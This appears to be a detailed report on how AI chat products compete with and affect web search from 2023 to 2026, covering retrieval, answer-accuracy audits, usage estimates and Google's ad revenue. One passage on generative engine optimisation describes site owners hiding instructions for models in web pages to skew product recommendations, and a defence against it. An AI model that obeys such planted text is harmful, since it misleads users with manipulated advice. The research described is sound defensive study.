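Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saw the higher cost as an advantage over Google. He told the Financial Times in February 2023 that the gross margin of search would keep falling forever, according to Gelonghui Finance's *Microsoft declared war on Google's Microsoft CEO* (2023). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Google's annual gross margin on search and some related products had been between 76% and 82%. In another interview, which Thompson quotes, Nadella said he needed only a few more users, while his competitor "has to keep all of their users and all of their gross margin".

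This is the replacement effect from the challenger's side. If Google spent Morgan Stanley's figure of $6 billion a year and only kept its existing users, its margin would fall by about four percentage points. Microsoft had far fewer existing searches to pay for. In the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), Microsoft's finance executives valued each percentage point of the search advertising market at $2 billion in revenue. They acknowledged that the new Bing would cost more to run, but expected each new user to add to profit.

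Bing reportedly stayed at about 3% of the search market after it added chat, and analysts thought the chatbot needed at least $4 billion of infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *AI vs. Search Engines*. In February 2023, Nadella had said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", according to Bove's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (2023). Later that year he called this "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

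He had expected Google's incumbency to matter less this time, according to Bass (2023). But Google was still the default on nearly every phone, and Microsoft's search business was mostly on Windows computers. Even there, many people used Bing only to get to Google, and "google.com" was one of the most common searches on Bing. Bing's quality was probably not the main obstacle, since many Google users kept Bing after trying it in the 2024 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but improving it could not win over people who never tried it.

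Chat also didn't help with many of the most common searches, such as finding a bank's login page. People who wanted a conversation could use ChatGPT, which had an enormous audience before Bing Chat opened, and keep using Google for everything else.

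## How chat products answer a query and how good the answers are, 2023 to 2026

A chat product can answer a question from what its language model learned in training, or it can look up web pages and write an answer from those. ChatGPT started without access to the web, but the main products now have it. Suppose someone asks which museums in Chicago are open late this Thursday and whether any of them are free. The product goes through roughly these steps:

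1. The model judges whether it needs to search. A question about this Thursday should trigger a search, while one about the causes of the First World War may not.
2. It turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "Chicago museums late opening Thursday" and "Chicago museums free admission".
3. A retrieval system looks these up in an index of the web. It can combine keyword matching with a comparison of meanings, so that a page about "evening hours" also matches "open late".
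4. The system ranks what it found and passes the most promising passages to the model. The other pages play no part in the answer.
5. The model writes the answer and attaches citations to particular statements.
6. If the user then asks which of them have parking, the model still has the earlier exchange as part of its input, so it can tell what "them" means. It then judges again whether to search.

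An answer can go wrong at any of these steps, and the errors compound. Suppose only one page has the right opening hours. If the product searches 90% of the time, finds that page in 80% of its searches, gives the model the right passage in 80% of those cases and reports it correctly 95% of the time, the user gets the right hours about 55% of the time. A model that never misreported a passage would raise that to only 58%.

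*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of how web pages get into generated answers. In one of them, ChatGPT skipped the web search in 57.8% of runs, though the study used only a small set of Swiss questions. The same study tested four products with identical questions over 45 days. If two answers to a question from different days each cited ten sources, they would typically share five or six. Answers from the same day differed about as much, so asking each question only once can give a misleading picture of a product.

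### Whose index the answers come from

Google's Gemini and AI Mode use Google's own index, and Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing's. OpenAI had to use another company's index, and ChatGPT's search feature relied on Bing's at first. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Search Is Powered By Bing's Index & More* reports that a Bing product manager confirmed this.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the Google antitrust case that OpenAI had "significant quality issues" with search data from partners other than Google. OpenAI wanted better data and asked to work with Google, which refused, according to Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index*. OpenAI then seems to have obtained Google's results without permission. In August 2025 the news site The Information reported that ChatGPT was answering questions on news and sports partly with Google results copied by a company called SerpApi,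 according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025). Search Engine Land added that SerpApi's other customers reportedly included Perplexity, Apple and Meta. OpenAI had publicly named only its own crawler, Bing and licensed publishers as sources.

OpenAI has also been building its own index since 2023 and aims to answer 80% of queries from it. For two months in summer 2026, the data that ChatGPT sent to users' browsers included a label for the source of each search result. Rudzki found four labels, including "Labrador", which he identifies as OpenAI's own index, with separate sections for news, shopping, local businesses, medicine and other subjects. The other three belonged to outside services that copy search results. When a colleague of his asked ChatGPT about a website that normally had no visitors from search, Google's records for the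 site showed a spike on the days he asked.

Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if companies think the subject is complicated. The labels are direct evidence of which suppliers OpenAI used, but they don't show how often it used each one. Turley's testimony suggests that OpenAI is a long way from answering every query from its own index. He said that even with Google's index data, it would need at least five years to find out whether it could.

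Chat companies can buy search results, but they are expensive. Microsoft closed its older service for selling Bing results in August 2025 and directed customers to newer products made for AI, while Brave, a small rival, charges $5 per 1,000 lookups, according to Sacra's *OpenAI competition threatens SerpApi*. That is half a cent per lookup, more than twice Morgan Stanley's 2023 estimate of the cost of a whole Google search. A question that needs four lookups would cost two cents in search fees, on top of the cost of running the model.

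ChatGPT's partial dependence on Google also affects Google's incentives. If Google's results on current events got worse, some of ChatGPT's answers probably would too, so users would gain less by switching to ChatGPT.

### What counts as a good answer

The answer about museums is correct if its statements are true, and complete if it includes every museum the user would want to know about. It is well supported if the cited pages contain what it attributes to them. It is fresh if the hours still apply this Thursday. A good answer also saves the user time compared with reading the pages. It should give the user some chance of noticing a mistake, for instance by showing where each statement came from.

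An answer can do well on some of these and badly on others. It may make a true statement but cite a page that never mentions it, or it may faithfully summarize an outdated page and so be well supported but wrong. This is one reason published error rates vary so much.

### Experiments with people using chat and search

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to compare five pairs of cars and decide which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some got links from Bing, while others got prose answers from a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The researchers chose the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong.

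| | Links from Bing | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per comparison | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

For the fifth pair of cars, the model often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the 30 people who asked it only once, 23 chose the wrong car. Yet the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable, and competition can do little about errors that users don't notice.

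In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the tool warned people by marking in red any number to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less. The warning raised accuracy on the hard comparison from 26% to 53%, mainly because people asked again.

Later experiments used better models than GPT-3.5. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four political topics, such as immigration and climate change. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others searched the web. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by nearly the same amount. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the web searchers about 20. In a further trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o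 to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs made no measurable difference.

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reached a less favourable conclusion from seven experiments with 10,462 people. According to PsyPost, 1,104 people in the first experiment used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used a chatbot tended to write shorter and more generic advice. infoDOCKET (2025) reported that 1,501 other people, who read such advice without knowing how the writers had researched it, rated the chatbot-based advice as less helpful and were less willing to follow it. The difference remained when both groups of writers saw identical facts. It also appeared among Google users, between those who read the ordinary results and those who read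 an AI Overview.

These findings are compatible, because Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people believed true statements, while Melumad and Yun measured what people could do with what they had learned. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), a small field experiment, fits the same pattern. Participants spent eight days learning about nutrition using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI answers turned off. The Google group scored 12.86 on the final test and the ChatGPT group 11.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearest gap was on a question that required interpreting a nutrition label, which 95% of the Google group and 57% of the ChatGPT group got right.

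Only 35 of the 80 participants finished that experiment, and more of the ChatGPT group dropped out, so the test scores are weak evidence. Their diaries are more informative about how people check answers. Google users described checking a fact in 22% of their entries, compared with 7% for ChatGPT users. Google users also described choosing sources for their credibility in 31% of entries, which ChatGPT users never mentioned.

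Adding links to the answers doesn't solve this problem. When Melumad and Yun gave about 800 people a version of ChatGPT with links, only about a quarter clicked any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a panel's browsing records and found that people on Google clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits.

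Search companies can run much larger tests on their own users. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports that Baidu, the Chinese search engine, sent 1% of its traffic to a new AI search system and compared these users with those on the old one. Users of the new system reworded their queries 1.45% less often, and the number of daily users was 1.85% higher. That suggests a modest improvement, although Baidu had an interest in reporting one. On Google, AI Overviews did not make users more satisfied in a randomised field experiment cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

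### How often the answers and citations are wrong

Audits test the product instead of its users, usually by putting a fixed set of questions to it and checking the replies. The best-known results come from quite different tests:

| When | Products | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity, YouChat | A sentence that its citations did not fully support | 48.5% |
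| March 2025 | ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Grok-2, Grok-3, Gemini, Copilot | Wrong information about the source of a news excerpt | Over 60% |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | A news answer with at least one significant problem | 45% |
| March–April 2026 | Google AI Overviews | A claim that the cited pages did not support | 11.0% |
| August 2026 | Six chatbots, including Gemini and Meta AI | Leaving a false claim in the question unchallenged | 6.7% |

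The tests count different things, so the falling numbers do not show that errors became that much rarer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* checked 98,020 claims, about 13 for each AI Overview. It found that 11% of the claims lacked support, but 58% of the AI Overviews contained at least one such claim, so either figure could be reported as the result.

The 2023 figure comes from the study by Liu and colleagues that Martinez describes. They also found that about a quarter of citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

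The Tow Center at Columbia University published the unusually demanding March 2025 test in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took 200 excerpts from articles by 20 publishers and checked how well each of the eight tools could find and cite the originals, according to TechIssuesToday. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok-3 94%, eWeek reported. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the tools rarely indicated uncertainty. But few people use a chat product to trace a quotation, so the test is better evidence about citations than about answers to ordinary questions.

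Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged four chat products' answers to questions about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a study published by the EBU, the broadcasters' own association. Gemini's answers had significant problems 76% of the time, mostly with sourcing, which raised the average for the four products considerably, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Across all four, 20% of answers had a major problem with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

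This study also provides the best like-for-like comparison, because the BBC had run a similar test earlier in 2025. For questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests, according to the EBU and BBC. The judges worked for organisations whose reporting these products summarise, which may have made them strict about attribution, but that would have affected both tests.

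Audits can also overstate errors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* counted claims as unsupported when Google cited social media pages or videos that the researchers' system could not read. If all the affected claims were supported, the rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The system could also wrongly mark live information as unsupported. An AI Overview might give the correct temperature from Google's weather feed, but the researchers copied the cited page hours or days later, when the temperature had changed.

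The August 2026 test is the only one in the table that also put its questions to search engines. National Public Radio and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers. The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, where the relevant links on the first page offered only false information (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries above the links did worse than the links, mainly because of Bing's summaries, while Google's were mostly right.

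Google objected that such questions are rare. They also suit a chatbot, because it can reject the question, while a search engine matches the words of a query, and pages that repeat a false story are likely to contain those words. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that a list of links is always safer.

### Which questions suit which form

A written answer adds little when someone only wants to reach a known site, and Google seems to agree. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that, in its sample of trending queries, Google generated an answer for 3.4% of two-word queries and 58.1% of those with six or more words.

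Good answers to local and live questions depend more on data than on writing. Google has its own maps and weather feeds, while ChatGPT gets local information from Yelp, Tripadvisor and, indirectly, Google Maps, according to Rudzki. ChatGPT also keeps stored copies of many pages to respond quickly, and these can be out of date. This matters little for an encyclopedia article, but it could lead ChatGPT to recommend a restaurant that has just closed.

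For shopping, chat's advantage depends on how well people know what they want. The participants who compared cars in 2023 had an exact criterion, and a prose answer halved their time. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) studied a less exact choice, a night out. Residents of New York and New Jersey chose from several thousand real events using menus and a keyword box, a chatbot, or menus combined with an AI search box. Some had a chance to win tickets to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

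People who had only the chatbot spent 26% longer than the others. Those with both menus and AI valued their chosen event about 22% more than the chatbot users, but no more than people with ordinary menus. The chatbot worked as well as the menus for people looking for a particular artist or team, but badly for people who were just browsing. Without a menu, they had to guess what was on offer and often asked for kinds of events that weren't in the catalogue. They also put so much effort into writing requests that they tended to accept one of the first suggestions. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4 made no significant difference, which suggests the problem was the empty chat box, not the model.

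*Talk2X* (2025) seems to show the opposite. People asked to find a dataset that interested them took about half as long with a chatbot as with a website's own search. But this measures only how quickly they chose, and Allu and Kagan's participants show that an easy first suggestion isn't always the best one.

Research that takes many steps should suit chat products best, since they can run several searches and combine the results. Keyword search handles long, detailed queries poorly, according to a review of earlier work in *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026). *Rethinking Search* (2025), a small study of university students, found that those using only a chatbot finished their assignments in about 19 minutes and those using only Google in 24. Students who used both took 30 minutes but were the most accurate, so chatbots and search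 seem to work better together for short assignments. The study doesn't show how well the products handle a question that would take a person days.

### How sites try to influence the answers

Many website owners now try to get their pages into generated answers as well as to rank highly in search results. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation and often repeat a claim that it can increase a page's visibility by up to 40%. The claim comes from a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which Martinez examines in detail.

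For each of 10,000 queries, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and asked it to write an answer. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured how much of the answer came from it, giving more weight to text near the beginning. Adding quotations to the page raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%, while filling it with keywords instead lowered its share to 17.7%.

But the model had already received the page, so the test did not measure whether a search would find it. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 experiment with 171,003 documents, included the search step. Rewriting the main text of pages to attract citations made them about 9% less likely to appear among the first 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited. A gain for one page can also be a loss for another. In a benchmark called C-SEO Bench, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject produced significant gains,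 and the gains shrank as more sites used the same technique.

The most reliable ways for a page to get cited are to answer the question directly and to appear early in the material the model receives. Clear, relevant pages deserve attention, but one study in Martinez's review found that when pages conflicted, models gave more weight to a page's relevance to the question than to signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references. A confident page with poor evidence could therefore get more weight than it deserves.

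Site owners can also write text for the model rather than for human readers, including hidden instructions. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) used such text to raise the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The experiment shows that a third party can distort a recommendation without paying the company that runs the chat product. It does not measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers controlled the pages and the companies have since changed their products.

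Some of the cited sources may be machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Of the cited pages that a detection program could read, it classified about 16% as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and a machine-written page isn't necessarily wrong. But several pages generated from the same material could look like independent confirmation.

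There is little evidence that optimisation brings a site more visitors. On one website, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owners optimised some of its pages, but visits to the other pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. The researchers estimated that optimisation accounted for a further 1.8-fold increase, although a check using a made-up start date suggested this could have been chance.

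Companies can filter out some manipulation. One defence compares retrieved documents with one another before ranking them, and it cut the success of some attacks by up to 80%. Martinez points out that stricter filters may also remove small businesses that are honestly describing what they sell.

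## How much searching has moved to chat, 2023 to 2026

People now ask chat products many questions they would once have typed into Google. They also use chat for things no search engine offers, and some chat answers lead them to search Google for more information. Estimates of ChatGPT's search volume range from well under 1% of Google's to about 20%, mostly because they count different things.

### What counts as a search

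The highest estimate is OpenAI's own. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as counting every question for which ChatGPT searches the web. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a broader definition from the same interview, covering anything people would traditionally have taken to a search engine.

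The two definitions give different totals. A question that ChatGPT answers without searching the web fits only the broader one, while a request to draft a letter might fit only the narrower one if ChatGPT checks a fact online in the process. Fry also didn't say which figure for Google he was using.

In *Google Search is 373x bigger than ChatGPT search* (March 2025), Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro estimated that Google handled 373 times as many searches as ChatGPT. ChatGPT grew quickly over the next 20 months, but not 75-fold. With Google at about 14 billion searches a day, Fishkin's ratio implies about 38 million a day on ChatGPT. Yet ChatGPT was receiving a billion messages a day, and another study had found that 30% of its prompts resembled traditional searches. That would mean 300 million searches a day on ChatGPT, and Google would have handled about 47 times as many. The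 two estimates would agree if Fishkin's counted whole conversations of eight messages each.

The best evidence on what people type into ChatGPT comes from a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard. They analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, using software to sort the messages so that no person read them. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. The share for writing fell from 36% to 24%, as United Nations University reported, and only 4.2% of messages concerned programming, according to National Review. The sample covered only consumer accounts, so it probably understates office work and coding.

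The researchers also sorted messages by purpose. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives 49% as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking ChatGPT to do a task and 11% as expressing something. Applying these shares to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages in mid-2025, and taking Google's volume as 13.7 billion searches a day, gives three quite different answers:

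| Messages counted as searches | Number per day | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.5 billion | 18% |
| Those asking for information or advice | 1.2 billion | 9% |
| Those seeking information | 0.6 billion | 4% |

Ehsan reports other estimates in the same range, 12% from Ahrefs and 7.5% from seoClarity, two companies that sell search marketing tools. Even a perfect count of chat messages wouldn't show how many Google searches they replaced. One request to compare three hotels might replace six searches, while an instruction like "make that shorter" replaces none.

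### Counting people and clicks

In autumn 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and a billion by October (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Monthly counts include people who open an app only once, so Gemini is further behind than these numbers suggest. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, also had more than a billion monthly users, but they are already using Google Search.

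The other chat products are much smaller than ChatGPT. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study of 308 American Chrome users, found that ChatGPT accounted for 60% of chatbot use, Gemini for 20%, Grok for 10%, Perplexity for 5%, Claude for 3% and Microsoft Copilot for 2%.

Few ChatGPT users have given up Google. The traffic analysts Similarweb found that 95% of them also used Google in both September 2025 and May 2026, although visits to AI products had grown by 70% in a year. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both* points out that one Google search a month is enough to count, so the 95% would include someone who now uses Google only to find shop opening hours.

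Similarweb's figures also leave out desktop apps and AI features built into other software. Panels that record browsing on computers miss phone use as well. In the Comscore panel used in several of the studies below, only about half of active households made a Google search in a given month, presumably because people do much of their searching on other devices.

Some market-share trackers, such as StatCounter, count the visitors that search engines send to a network of websites. This method undercounts the use of chat products, which often answer the question themselves. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that people clicked through to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, 74% of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through, so such a tracker would have missed their ChatGPT use.

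The size of the undercount is less clear. Few ChatGPT sessions led to other sites, but those that did seem to have led to many. The panel recorded about 0.41 outside visits per ChatGPT session, compared with 0.51 per Google query. But one session can contain several questions, so counting visits would still understate how much people ask ChatGPT.

### The same people before and after

To find out whether chat replaces searches, researchers need to know how much chat users would have searched without it. Three studies estimate this by comparing people who have just started using a chat product with people who start later. If searches fall by ten a week in the first group and by two in the second, the researchers attribute the difference of eight searches a week to the chat product.

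Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 American households in 2022 and 2023. They dated adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks of use, and used visits to email, shopping and news sites to adjust for changes in how much people were online. After adoption, searches fell slowly, and from about the 20th week they were more than 20% below their earlier average of 33 a week. Most chat products of the time couldn't look anything up on the web, so people were mainly replacing searches with answers the models had learned in training.

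Gholami and colleagues studied people who adopted chat products slightly later. They found a short-lived rise in searching and a lasting increase in the number of different websites visited. Among the 308 Chrome users, most browsing sessions that included a chatbot also included a search engine. These sessions covered about 21 websites on average, compared with 17 for search-only sessions. This suggests that people use the two together for bigger tasks, although a long session would also give them more time to use both.

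Shi and colleagues found both patterns in the same households. They followed 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT between late 2024 and mid-2025, while OpenAI was opening its web search feature to more users. Before adoption, these households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo.

| Time since adoption | Change in weekly searches | Change from earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 0 to 3 | +8.8 | +25% |
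| Weeks 4 to 19 | −5.7 | −16% |
| Weeks 20 to 30 | −13.8 | −39% |

The last figure is imprecise, and the true fall could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. People may also take up ChatGPT because of a change in their lives, such as looking for a new job, that would make them search more for a while anyway. Such a change could explain the early rise and a return to normal, but it doesn't easily explain a fall well below the household's starting level.

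On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. This provided a better test because users had no control over the date. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, but the households' other searches did not change on average, with a margin of error of about four a week. Households that had searched little beforehand cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or 36%, while heavier searchers showed no clear change.

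The result for light searchers is questionable because their ChatGPT use rose by only one session every nine weeks, and one session could hardly replace more than 30 searches. Perhaps their existing sessions began to replace searches once ChatGPT could look things up. The overall result also depends on the comparison group. An earlier draft, which Search Engine Journal describes, compared households that gained access with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude, and found a 9.4% fall in searches.

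In two separate periods, people searched less after they adopted chat, which is reasonably good evidence that chat eventually replaces some searches on desktop computers. The size of the effect is much less certain, and none of these studies shows what happens on phones.

### Apple's Safari figures and Google's reply

In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time. He blamed AI products. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

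Both statements could be true, because iPhone users can also search in Google's own app or in Chrome. Suppose Google gets 100 searches from Apple devices, 60 through Safari and 40 through those apps. If Safari drops to 57 and the apps rise to 45, Safari searches have fallen 5% while Google's total from Apple devices has risen 2%.

Neither company published the numbers behind its statement, and each had a reason to stress what it did. The court was considering whether to restrict Google's payments to Apple, and evidence that AI was already weakening Google made restrictions look less necessary. Google needed to calm its shareholders. Cue's testimony is decent evidence that searching in one browser had changed, but it doesn't show that Google as a whole was shrinking.

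In October 2026 Pichai said that Google's queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years. Taken literally, this rules out a collapse in Google's use. But Google gave no growth rate, and it hasn't explained how it counts queries in AI Mode. If each follow-up question counts as a query, a conversation of four questions would add four to the total, even if it replaced a single search. Queries in AI Mode are also about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

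Google has grown, but it might have grown faster without chat. Web search had nearly 5 billion users in 2025, according to Independent on Saturday (2025). If 1.2 billion of them used ChatGPT and cut their searches by 39%, Google would have about 9% fewer queries than it otherwise would. This is a rough upper guess, because it assumes that people everywhere, on every device, respond as strongly as the American desktop households did after 20 weeks.

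### Losing queries without losing revenue

A loss of that size could cost Google almost nothing or most of its search revenue. In the earlier example, 1,000 queries earned $48, and only 200 of them carried ads. Now suppose that 100 of those 200 concern things like insurance and hotels and earn $40 between them, while the other 100 concern things like socks and earn $8. If chat products take 100 queries, the cost depends on which ones they take:

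| Queries lost | Revenue lost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions without ads | $0 | 0% |
| An even mix of all queries | $4.80 | 10% |
| The 100 for socks and similar goods | $8 | 17% |
| The 100 for insurance and hotels | $40 | 83% |

The early evidence is closest to the first row. Padilla and colleagues found that questions and other informational searches fell, but searches for the name of a well-known website did not. The number of search ads people saw didn't fall significantly either.

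That may have changed once chat products could look up current prices and products. Shi and colleagues estimated that visits from search engines to consumer brands' websites fell by about 27% after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to everyone. The estimate was only weakly significant, and a second method produced a smaller one that was not distinguishable from zero. Fry said people increasingly used ChatGPT's web search for subjects including finance and health. Some of those questions, such as where to get a mortgage, are worth a lot to advertisers, but many have no advertising value.

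*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo 2026) reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and that the average price of a click rose 4%. Clicks had grown 11% over the first nine months, so growth was slowing even as Google reported its fastest query growth in years. Chat products may have been taking some of the searches that carry ads, or Google's own generated answers may have been producing fewer ad clicks.

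## Google's generated answers and their effect on clicks and revenue, 2023 to 2026

Like ChatGPT, the generated answers that Google has included in its search results since 2023 could take clicks away from its ads. In 2025 Google told investors that these answers were bringing in more searches. In October 2026 it said that one form of them earned less than ordinary search and had slowed its revenue growth.

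### From an opt-in test to the main result

Google first offered generated answers through the Search Generative Experience, a test that Americans could sign up for from May 2023. It placed a summary above the links, with a few sources beside it and a way to ask follow-up questions. Ads kept their usual places above and below. By the end of the year Google had opened the test to more than 120 countries, but people still had to sign up.

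In May 2024 Google renamed the summaries AI Overviews and began showing them to everyone in the United States. Within days, one included advice to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Google then limited the use of jokes and forum posts in the summaries. The episode shows that Google had some reason to worry about releasing LaMDA. But AI Overviews kept spreading, which suggests that Google could survive such mistakes.

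Cost was less of an obstacle by then. Pichai told investors in April 2024 that Google had cut the computing cost of a generated answer by 80% in a year. A cut of that size would bring analysts' 2023 estimate of 0.36 cents per answer down to about 0.07 cents.

Google opened AI Mode to all American users in May 2025. It works much like a chat product, with links that support the answer instead of forming the main list.

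| | Search Generative Experience | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | May 2023, to people who signed up | May 2024, to all US users | May 2025, to all US users |
| Main result | Links below a summary | Links below a summary, on some queries | A generated answer |
| Ads | Above and below the summary | Above, below and within the summary | Below and within answers; still a test in late 2025 |
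| Reach in October 2025 | Replaced | Over 2 billion users | Over 75 million daily users |

The user numbers for AI Overviews and AI Mode, both from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), measure different things. People use AI Overviews whenever Google shows one, but at that time they mostly had to choose AI Mode. Pichai said on the call that a core group was seeking out AI Mode, while others were casually trying it.

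Google has since blurred the difference between AI Overviews and AI Mode. In December 2025 it began testing a way to go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode on phones (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). By July 2026 Pichai was describing the two as "one seamless search experience". Users have no setting to turn either off, though they can pick a filter that shows only web links. AI Mode's growth to more than a billion monthly users therefore reflects where Google put it as well as how much people like it.

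### What Google claimed in 2025

Pichai called 2025 "an expansionary moment for Search". He said AI Overviews led people, especially younger ones, to search more, and that AI Mode was already adding to total queries. Search revenue reached $56.6 billion in the third quarter, 15% more than a year earlier.

An analyst asked on the same call how the new formats affected clicks per query, sales per click and prices. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, answered only that AI Overviews made money at "approximately the same rate", counting ads above, below and within the answer. He did not make the same claim about AI Mode, where Google was still testing ads, and said it was too early to discuss the results.

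Schindler did not explain how Google had made the comparison. Google also decides which queries get an AI Overview. If it left them off queries where they would take many clicks from ads, that choice would protect its revenue. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found ads on very few pages with an AI Overview, which fits this explanation, but its sample contained few shopping queries. Schindler's claim is good evidence that the AI Overviews Google chose to show were not costing it much, but it doesn't show that a good answer to any query would be harmless to ads.

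Google also expected language models to find more places for ads. Its AI Max product matches advertisers to queries they had not thought to bid on, and Schindler said that it had opened up "billions of net new queries" in one quarter. For example, a model can match a shoe shop's ad to a query about a sore knee and a hilly running route, even if the user never types "running shoes". *Monetizing Intelligence* assumes this effect. It could offset some of the clicks lost to generated answers, but Google did not report how much revenue the extra queries brought in.

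### Why growth slowed in 2026

For a while, revenue growth supported Google's optimism. Search revenue growth rose to 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*, and to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that people loved the AI features and were coming back to Search more. In the second quarter, growth slipped to 17%, on revenue of $63.27 billion. This was the first slowdown after four quarters of acceleration (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*).

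In the third quarter growth fell to 12%. Revenue was $63.35 billion, almost the same as in the quarter before and about $1.6 billion less than analysts had expected. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, lists the reasons that executives gave for the slowdown:

- Exchange rates had the largest effect of any single factor.
- Some retailers in Asia and the Pacific cut their advertising after the European Union ended an exemption for low-value imports.
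- Media and entertainment companies had spent heavily around the football World Cup and then returned to normal.
- AI Mode queries grew quickly and earned less than ordinary ones.
- Growth had begun to speed up in the third quarter of 2025, so the comparison with a year earlier was harder.

Forrester checked the first reason, exchange rates, against Alphabet's accounts. They added about a percentage point to the whole company's revenue growth in the second quarter and made almost no difference in the third. Search growth fell by five points, and Forrester estimates that exchange rates explain one or two. They could still be the largest single factor, but the others together would explain most of the slowdown. Forrester runs a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, which gives him a reason to stress AI Mode, but his arithmetic is easy to check.

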